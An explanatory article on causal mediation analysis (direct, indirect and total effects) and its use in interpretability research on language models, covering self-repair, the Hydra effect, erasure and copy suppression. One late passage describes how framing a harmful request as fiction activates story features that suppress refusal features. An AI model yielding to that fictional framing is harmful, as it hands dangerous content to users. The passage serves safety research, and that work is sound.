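# Direct, indirect and total effects in explaining what causes AI behaviour

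## What direct, indirect and total effects are

A cause can change an outcome directly, through intermediate steps, or both. A drug may act on a disease and also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the disease too. Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that separates these routes and measures the effect through each. Epidemiologists, social scientists and philosophers developed it for problems in medicine, law and policy. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, where causes also work through intermediate steps. For example, changing the prompt alters the activity of a model's internal components and the reasoning the model writes, and both can alter the answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the insides of language models and sorts it by the kind of intermediate step each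 study examines.

The choice of route matters because a cause can have opposite effects along different routes. Two researchers can therefore study the same system without error and report effects of opposite sign if one measures the cause's total effect and the other measures its effect along a single route. Researchers avoid this confusion by stating the estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to estimate.

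### Interventions and potential outcomes

Every effect along a route involves three variables. The treatment, X, is what someone changes. The outcome, Y, is what someone measures. The mediator, M, is affected by X and in turn affects Y. In the drug example, the treatment is the drug, the mediator is aspirin intake and the outcome is recovery.

Changing a variable here means intervening on it, that is, setting its value from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Observation is weaker evidence of a variable's effects. For example, patients who take a lot of aspirin may be sicker than the rest, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effects of the aspirin with those of the sickness. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning aspirin at random.

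Potential outcomes are the results that interventions would produce. In notation derived from the statistician Donald Rubin's, Y(x, m) is the value the outcome would take in a given case if someone set the treatment to x and the mediator to m. M(x) is the value the mediator would take if someone set the treatment to x and left the mediator alone. Let 0 be the baseline value of the treatment and 1 the new, or treated, value. An experiment that changes only the treatment compares Y(0, M(0)) with Y(1, M(1)), because the mediator takes whatever value results from the treatment.

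The notation can also express a mixture, such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome when a case gets the treatment but its mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a legal example. It quotes a US appeals court, for which the central question in a discrimination case was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and all else been equal. Suppose sex is the treatment, qualifications are the mediator and hiring is the outcome. The court's question is then whether Y(1, M(0)) differs from Y(0, M(0)), which means whether the decision would change if the applicant's sex were different but the qualifications stayed the same.

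### The effects and how they add up

Combining two settings of the treatment with two natural values of the mediator gives four potential outcomes. Each standard effect is the difference between two of these outcomes, except the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter chooses the mediator's value.

| Effect of X on Y, with mediator M | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
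| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) |
| Interaction | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) |

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and everything it affects can change too. A direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but we hold the mediator fixed. This is the pure direct effect if we hold the mediator at its baseline value, and the total direct effect if we hold it at the value the treatment would give it. An indirect effect is the change in the outcome when we hold the treatment fixed but change the mediator from its baseline value to the value the treatment would give it. This is the pure indirect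 effect if we hold the treatment at baseline, and the total indirect effect if we hold it at its treated value.

Simple algebra connects these quantities. Start from the total effect, then subtract and add Y(1, M(0)):

total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

= total indirect effect + pure direct effect

Subtracting and adding Y(0, M(1)) instead gives a different split:

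total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

= total direct effect + pure indirect effect

Each split pairs a pure effect with a total one. The two pure effects do not in general sum to the total effect, and the interaction is the gap between them and it:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction equals the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, and also the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect. It belongs to neither route alone. We can go from the baseline state to the treated state by switching on the direct route and then changing the mediator, or by taking these steps in reverse order. In either order, the effects of the two steps add up to the total effect, and the effect of the second step includes the interaction.

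Pearl writes the result as a difference. The total effect of going from baseline to treatment is the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger's philosophical analysis of these definitions, links the pure and total versions of the direct effect to questions that different people might have. For example, the treatment may be a contraceptive pill, the mediator pregnancy and the outcome thrombosis (a blood clot). A woman who does not take the pill may wonder how it would have affected her risk of a clot if it had made no difference to whether she became pregnant. Her question is about the pure direct effect. A woman who does take it may wonder what would have happened without it if her chance of pregnancy had stayed as low as the pill made it, and she needs the total direct effect.

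In linear systems, the pure and total versions of the direct effect are equal, as are those of the indirect effect. If M = aX plus noise and Y = bM + cX plus noise, then a one-unit change in X has a direct effect of c, an indirect effect of ab, and a total effect of ab + c. Because the interaction is zero, we can speak of "the" direct effect and "the" indirect effect without ambiguity.

### Worked examples

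Take a system in which M = X and Y = 2X − 3M. At baseline everything is 0. Setting X to 1 while M stays at 0 raises Y to 2, so the direct effect is +2. Moving M to 1 while X stays at 0 lowers Y to −3, so the indirect effect is −3. When X changes and M follows, Y falls to −1. A researcher who measures the total effect of X on Y reports that X lowers Y, and a researcher who holds M still reports that X raises it. Both are right. (A researcher who divides the indirect effect by the total effect to get the "share" that M carries will get 3, or 300%.)

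If M = X still holds but Y is 1 when either X or M is 1, and 0 otherwise, each route alone is enough to make Y 1. The pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the total effect are all 1, so the interaction must be −1. Weinberger describes adding the two pure effects in such a case as double counting. The total direct and total indirect effects, by contrast, are both 0, because they measure what changes when one route is removed from the treated state, and the remaining route still keeps Y at 1.

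In the opposite case, Y is 1 only if both X and M are 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, who wrote *The Book of Why*. In it, a drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and proteins then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so both pure effects are 0 and the total effect is entirely interaction.

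| M = X in every column | Y = 2X − 3M | Y = 1 if X or M is 1 | Y = 1 if X and M are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0, 1) | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total effect | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total direct effect | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1 | 1 |

There is one controlled direct effect for each value of the mediator. In the either-or system, it is 1 when M is set to 0, and 0 when M is set to 1. In a medical example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The pure direct effect of the drug on this patient's recovery is zero because the patient's baseline aspirin intake is zero, but the controlled direct effect is nonzero if the doctor sets the intake to some positive dose.

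These quantities suit different decisions. A doctor who plans to prescribe the same aspirin dose to everybody needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. A manufacturer who plans to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the average pure direct effect, because patients will still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the model has no variable that could be held fixed to block the direct route, as holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect one.

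The statistician Tyler VanderWeele related the controlled direct effect to the other effects by splitting the total effect into four parts, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains. The pure direct effect is divided into the controlled direct effect at a reference value of the mediator and a "reference interaction", which is the pure direct effect minus the controlled one. In the either-or system with the reference value M = 1, the controlled direct effect is 0, the reference interaction is 1, the interaction defined above is −1 and the pure indirect effect is 1. These sum to the total effect of 1.

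### From Hesslow's pill to Pearl's definitions

The philosopher Germund Hesslow introduced the example of the contraceptive pill in 1976. The pill can cause thrombosis through a chemical it produces in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The direct effect is therefore harmful and the indirect effect, through pregnancy, is protective, as in the system Y = 2X − 3M. If the two effects cancel, the pill and thrombosis show no correlation. Pearl points out that the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship that carries over from one society to another.

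Philosophers of the time defined causes as events that raise the probability of their effects, and the pill was hard to fit to this definition. Ellery Eells denied that there was any population in which the pill was relevant to thrombosis in two ways. Nancy Cartwright thought there was, and proposed holding pregnancy fixed for the women in whom the pill was not what prevented it. Weinberger, who reviews the dispute, thinks both were wrong to look for differences between groups of women, because the two routes show up in what would happen to the same woman if her pill use and pregnancy were set differently.

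Christopher Hitchcock's *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001) resolves the puzzle differently, by distinguishing the net effect of a cause from its component effects along particular routes. On this view, the pill can prevent thrombosis on net and still promote it through the blood chemical, and the puzzle comes from using one word for two relations. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) argues more generally that philosophers should stop looking for "the" causal relation, since there are many. As evidence, Hitchcock cites the index of Pearl's textbook on causality, which gives Pearl's definitions of total effect, direct effect, indirect effect and several others, but none of causation itself. Weinberger accepts the distinction but objects that it leaves the net effect and the component effects unconnected. The two ways of splitting the total effect connect them.

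Those splits came from epidemiology. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) defined effects that make sense even when the relationships between variables aren't linear. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of Robins's work, gives the example of working out what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks runs through pathways that don't involve high blood pressure.

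Robins and Greenland also showed that the most common way to estimate a direct effect can give biased answers. That method was to adjust for the mediator, for instance by comparing only patients with the same blood pressure. Weinberger's bathtub example shows how such a bias can arise. The rate at which water enters a tub is unrelated to the size of its drain, but among tubs with the same water level, those with bigger drains tend to have faster taps. Similarly, if a hidden factor raises blood pressure and also causes heart attacks, quitters and smokers with equal blood pressure will tend to differ in that factor.

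The other warning was that randomising the treatment does not separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, in which each patient gets both treatments in turn. A trial with two groups shows Y(0, M(0)) for some patients and Y(1, M(1)) for others, but not the mixture Y(1, M(0)), which is needed to separate the effects. To see the mixture, an experimenter would have to know what each treated patient's mediator would have been without treatment.

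Pearl stated conditions under which data can fill the gap. In the simplest case, where no hidden factor links treatment, mediator and outcome, the average pure direct effect is

Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] × P(M = m | X = 0)

The term in brackets is the controlled direct effect at a given mediator value, and the formula averages these effects according to how often each value occurs at baseline. Statisticians still argue about the assumptions behind the formula. Naimi and colleagues (2014) trace much of the dispute to "cross-world" quantities such as Y(1, M(0)), which combine what would happen under treatment with what would happen without it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids these quantities and poses questions about mediation that future randomised trials could answer.

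### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl renamed Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect the natural direct effect. The term "natural indirect effect" now refers to two quantities. Pearl's version keeps the treatment at baseline, so it is the pure indirect effect, and it and the natural direct effect sum to the total effect only when the interaction is zero. Writers who want two terms that always sum to the total effect pair the natural direct effect with the total indirect effect, which they also call the natural indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes the effects with longer names, including "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

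The phrase "natural indirect effect" is also ambiguous in research on language models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, follow VanderWeele in using it for the total indirect effect, and they show that this effect contains an interaction term inside these models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, cite Pearl's definition. Yet both groups describe the same computation, in which the experimenter runs the model on an ordinary, "clean" input but gives one component the value it would have had on an altered input. Méloux and colleagues call the clean input the baseline, so the result is a pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the clean input the treatment, so the result, with its sign reversed, is a total indirect effect. To interpret the phrase, a reader has to know which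 input the experimenters held fixed and which one they call the baseline.

From here on, "pure indirect effect" means Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and "total indirect effect" means Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). "Direct effect" without an adjective means the pure direct effect. The word "natural" appears only in quotations.

### Effects along a chosen path

With several mediators, a treatment X can affect an outcome Y by more than two routes, and a researcher may care about one of them. Pearl defined the path-specific effect for this purpose. The researcher draws the causal system as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it acts on, and chooses the arrows that make up the route of interest. The path-specific effect is the change in Y when X changes but only the chosen arrows transmit the change, while every other arrow transmits the value it would have carried at baseline. The direct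 effect is the special case in which the only chosen arrow is the one from X to Y, and the indirect effect is the case in which all the other arrows are chosen.

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when experiments can determine the effect that one variable has on another through only some of the causal paths between them. Their example is AZT, an early AIDS drug. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. Experiments can determine AZT's effect on survival with the painkiller route switched off, but not with the antibiotic route switched off.

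Pneumonia is the obstacle because it affects survival both directly, along an arrow that stays on, and through antibiotics, along a route that is off. The calculation therefore needs both the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT and the pneumonia the same patient would have at the same time without it. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it must take one value along one route and a different value along another, like a witness who changes their story. They proved that when a diagram contains one, no number of experiments that set variables to chosen values can determine the effect. Without one, such experiments are enough, provided that no hidden factor acts on two variables at once. The problem does not arise in linear systems.

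The proof uses two populations, each made up of three equally common types of patient, and a witness R that is either 0 or 1. In the first population, the treatment changes R from 0 to 1 in one type and from 1 to 0 in the other two. In the second, R is always 1 in one type, always 0 in another, and changes from 1 to 0 in the third. Any trial gives identical results in both populations, because R equals 1 in two thirds of patients without the treatment and in one third with it. But the treatment changes R for every patient in the first population and for only a third of patients in the second. Avin and colleagues added an outcome that depends on R by two routes and let the treatment act through only one of them. The outcome then had a probability of 1 in the first population and 5/6 in the second.

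### What computer experiments make easier

A neural network removes several of these obstacles. An experimenter can run it on one input, record the value of any internal variable, then run it on a changed input and insert the recorded value. This gives Y(1, M(0)) for a single case, which no trial on patients can show. As Méloux and colleagues note, the effect of a component for a fixed input and a fixed alteration of it can be computed exactly. Repeated runs also make the recanting witness less of a problem, because the experimenter can look up both of its values for the same input. If a program makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples words, the experimenter must repeat those choices exactly or average over many runs.

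The experimenter must still choose which effect to estimate. A computer can calculate the pure indirect effect as easily as the total indirect effect, and in the either-or system these are 1 and 0. The experimenter must also choose what value to insert. Mueller and colleagues list values from another input, a constant such as zero, and added noise among the usual options, and they warn that these identify different components as influential. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's measured importance depends on the inputs and on how the experimenter altered them, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

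When interventions are easy, it is also easy to produce states that would never occur without them. In all the worked examples M equals X, so no run without an intervention has X at 1 and M at 0. Every pure direct effect in those examples therefore describes the system in a state that only an experimenter can produce. That is the right comparison for some questions, but it may not be for questions about what the system will do in ordinary use.

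The definitions also assume that the outcome in each case depends only on that case's own treatment and mediator. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Network Data with Graph Neural Network*, point out that this assumption typically fails for people in a social network. Direct and indirect effects then lose their clear meaning and cannot be separated from the influence of neighbours. AI agents that exchange messages present a similar problem.

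Finally, whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the researcher includes in the diagram as the treatment, mediator and outcome. In Hesslow's case, the pill's direct effect runs through a blood chemical, and it counts as direct only because the chemical isn't listed as a mediator. If a researcher measures the chemical and leaves out pregnancy, the route through the chemical becomes indirect, and the pill's direct effect on thrombosis is the protective effect of avoiding pregnancy. With the numbers from the first worked example, this change of mediator alone moves the direct effect from +2 to −3.

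## Self-repair: when removing a component changes little

To find out what one part of a language model does, researchers often remove it and see what happens to the output. The treatment is the output of that part, the mediators are the later parts, and the outcome is the model's prediction. Removing a part that strongly promotes an answer sometimes barely changes the prediction, because changes in the output of later parts make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. As with Hesslow's pill, the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, and an experiment that measures only the total effect can miss both.

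### How a component reaches the output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers called the residual stream at each token's position. A transformer's components read the stream and add their output to it, layer by layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain thousands of neurons and process each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

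After the last layer, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, by projecting the stream onto a direction specific to that token. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

Because the stream is a sum of outputs, the logit is a sum too (leaving out a constant):

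logit = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) · w / S

Here c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the components and w is the direction of the token, so component i adds cᵢ · w / S to the logit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the component's direct effect. Setting the component's output to zero, while holding S and all later components at their usual values, would change the logit by exactly this amount. Calculating the direct effect from this formula is called direct logit attribution, and it takes only one ordinary run of the model.

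Ablation measures a component's total effect by replacing its output and letting everything after it respond. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on some other text (resample ablation). Later components may also depend on the original output, so we might expect ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests.

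### The name movers and their backups

The first known case of self-repair came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is known as indirect object identification (IOI). They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

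Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then steer later heads away from that name. Finally, three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name mover heads with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the model should fail without these heads if they carry out the last step. When the researchers measured direct effects again, they found that other heads had taken over, and they called the eight with the largest effects backup name mover heads. In ordinary runs, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names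 equally, and two mostly copied the subject.

Removing heads one at a time tends to miss such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.50 expected by chance. The probability rose to 0.94 when the heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed.

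### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model and called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct effect of its output on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating it. The ablation replaced the layer's output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts.

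For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. At layer 23, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and this compensation explained 92% of the variance. When middle layers were ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablation still lowered the logit somewhat.

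McGrath and colleagues use two toy systems to show what a total effect of zero can hide. In both, x takes the value of an input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component's contribution.

- **Erasure:** f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 as long as x equals u, and f is u if x is missing, so y is u with or without x.

Removing x has no total effect on y in either system, but x supplies the whole output in the self-repair system and none of it in the erasure system. We can tell the systems apart by what the later component contributes in an ordinary run, which is −u in the erasure system and nothing in the self-repair system.

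### Self-repair on ordinary text

The IOI and factual prompts are narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where both changes result from ablating the head, and the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement has a direct effect of about zero. If the logit changes by only −0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. With ablation as the treatment, the change in the logit is the total effect and the change in the head's direct effect is the pure direct effect. Self-repair is therefore the total indirect effect of the ablation on the logit, with everything after the head as the mediator.

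Rushing and Nanda ran the test on a million tokens of training text from Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Many heads in this and other models showed self-repair, mostly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average, since the logit still fell.

Self-repair was also very noisy. When the experimenters removed a single head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the effects of removing it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

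Part of it needs no response from any component. In the Pythia models, nothing comes after a head in the last layer except layer normalisation, yet such heads showed self-repair too. To see why, let r be the final residual stream, so that the logit is r · w / S. Ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the normalisation factor from S to S′. The new logit is

(r + Δh) · w / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

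where ΔDE = Δh · w / S is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by the smaller number enlarges everything that remains. For example, if the logit is 10, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling alone produces self-repair of 0.19.

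The size of this contribution depends on how the component is ablated. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that self-repair due to layer normalisation amounts to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Their appendix shows that this is what the figure measures, although they sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. They calculated it on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because some raw ratios were extreme. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

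### Erasure neurons and copy suppression

Other self-repair comes from components that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the head's direct effect was x. By the definition above, the self-repair is 0.7x.

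Rushing and Nanda found such erasure neurons in the last MLP layer of several models. A few of them often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens.

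Attention heads can do the same thing, and this explains the negative name movers in the IOI task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. This mechanism, copy suppression, accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on predictions for ordinary web text.

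In the IOI task, the name movers promote "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and compared every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair.

The name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to "Mary", so when that output is removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could not identify exactly which signal the backup heads respond to. Removing the direction for the correct name from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads.

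### Large direct effects that come to nothing

Erasure also leads to the opposite mistake of treating a component as important because its direct effect is large. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a small four-layer model. In 300 samples of text, six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of what a first-layer head, L0H2, had written to the residual stream. When the researchers hid L0H2's output from those six heads, 91% of it was still in the stream after that layer, compared with 12% in an ordinary run. One possible reason is that the stream has limited room, and removing old output frees space for later components.

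Direct logit attribution assigns L0H2 a contribution to the prediction and the erasing heads an opposite one. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. A researcher who looked only at direct effects might report that L0H2 supports an answer and the later heads oppose it, when the later heads are mostly removing L0H2's output.

Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which L0H2 appears to matter. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution indicates that L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when they fed this head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, while those of four other heads changed sharply, so L0H2 cannot be using the prompt to choose between the two words. The test compared only direct contributions, so the evidence that later heads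 cancel L0H2's contribution comes from the erasure experiments.

Clean-up appears to be common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output on average pointed partly against the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). The exceptions were Microsoft's Phi models and GPT-2, which much of the earlier work on self-repair used.

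To test for causation, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output reached the next. The next layer's output opposed it more when they doubled it and less when they reduced it, and the relationship was roughly linear. When they removed it completely, the next layer's output could even point in the same direction as the removed output. This effect was strongest in early layers.

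### Why self-repair occurs

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model also shows self-repair and was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work without them.

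Rushing and Nanda discuss the "iterative inference" hypothesis, on which the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer updates it in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error. If a head that normally does some job is removed, a later head may do the job instead, because the stream still lacks the result. The hypothesis fits the finding that backup heads move names on other kinds of text, and also in the IOI task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But some heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

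Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation: the later components oppose the earlier one all the time, and ablation merely releases this opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their usual values to the values they would have for the opposite verdict.

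A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should show no response at first and then a jump, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion. Of 81 later units, 68 responded with a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses at settings in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the name movers.

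This account fits erasure neurons, copy suppression and the nearly linear responses Patrawala and colleagues observed, but there is weaker evidence that it explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one true-or-false task, chose units whose outputs relate to words about truth and falsity, and found three IOI heads that did not fit. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. However, the two figures measure different things, and swapping in the value for the opposite verdict does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector as removal does.

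### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Using IOI prompts, they removed heads that retrieve the right name until the lost direct effect on the logit difference was 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the loss remained.

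Copy suppression explains part of the contrast. In the smallest model, the suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1, so it can rise a lot when they stop suppressing. In the largest, they lower it by only 0.2.

Repair still occurred in the larger models. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed a direct effect of about 0.8 and held the responding heads at their usual outputs. The table shows how much the logit difference then fell, with negative numbers indicating a rise.

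| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall with all heads free to respond | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 (0.71 with heads held) | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

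In the three smallest models, holding the later heads fixed shows that the model was relying on the removed heads, even though an ordinary ablation would suggest that the removed heads had no use.

The difference between model sizes matters to engineers who compress models to make them cheaper to run. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the retrieval heads at low precision, 55% of the lost direct effect reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. Compression that seems harmless in a small model may therefore damage a larger one. These results come from one narrow task. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) report that models with up to 32 billion parameters can recover from corrupted input text, which they treat as a separate problem.

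### What "nothing changed" can support

Suppose a team removes a head, sees no change in the output, and concludes that the head does not matter. They are right if "matter" means that the output depends on the head while the rest of the model is intact, at least for the inputs and the replacement they tried. An engineer who wants to delete heads to save computation needs to know this total effect, which includes any self-repair that helps preserve the output.

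A head whose removal changes little may still contribute in ordinary runs, and the model may need it after losing other heads. In the IOI task, the name movers supply the answer even though removing them lowers the logit difference by only 5%. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that produces it in the intact model or the ones that would have replaced it.

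The easiest check is to compare the head's total effect with its direct effect. If only the direct effect is large, later components are either repairing the loss or erasing the head's output. Holding those components at their usual values, as Gupta and colleagues did, shows how much of the head's contribution they were masking. Removing the head together with its suspected backups shows whether the backups could compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda also suggest either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs layer normalisation most.

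They don't think self-repair makes ablation useless for finding the components behind a behaviour. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects still stand out after partial repair. Errors are more likely for components of borderline importance, and in narrow tasks where repair is complete.

Studies of refusal, models' trained tendency to turn down harmful requests, face the same problem. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) examined features, patterns of internal activity that researchers link to a concept. When the experimenters removed an earlier feature, other features critical to refusal became active again. A model that still refuses after losing one feature may therefore have been using that feature before it was removed.

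A feature's inactivity can also mislead researchers. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes safety features that seem irrelevant to a harmful prompt only because other features suppress them. For example, an attacker may present a request as fiction. This activates "story" features, which suppress the features that would have led to a refusal. A researcher who studies only the active features will overlook the ones whose inactivity allowed the model to give the harmful answer.

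## What activation patching measures

The self-repair experiments removed a component and measured how the answer changed. In activation patching, a researcher picks two prompts that lead a model to different answers and asks how much of the difference passes through one component. The prompt is now the treatment, the component is the mediator and the answer is the outcome.

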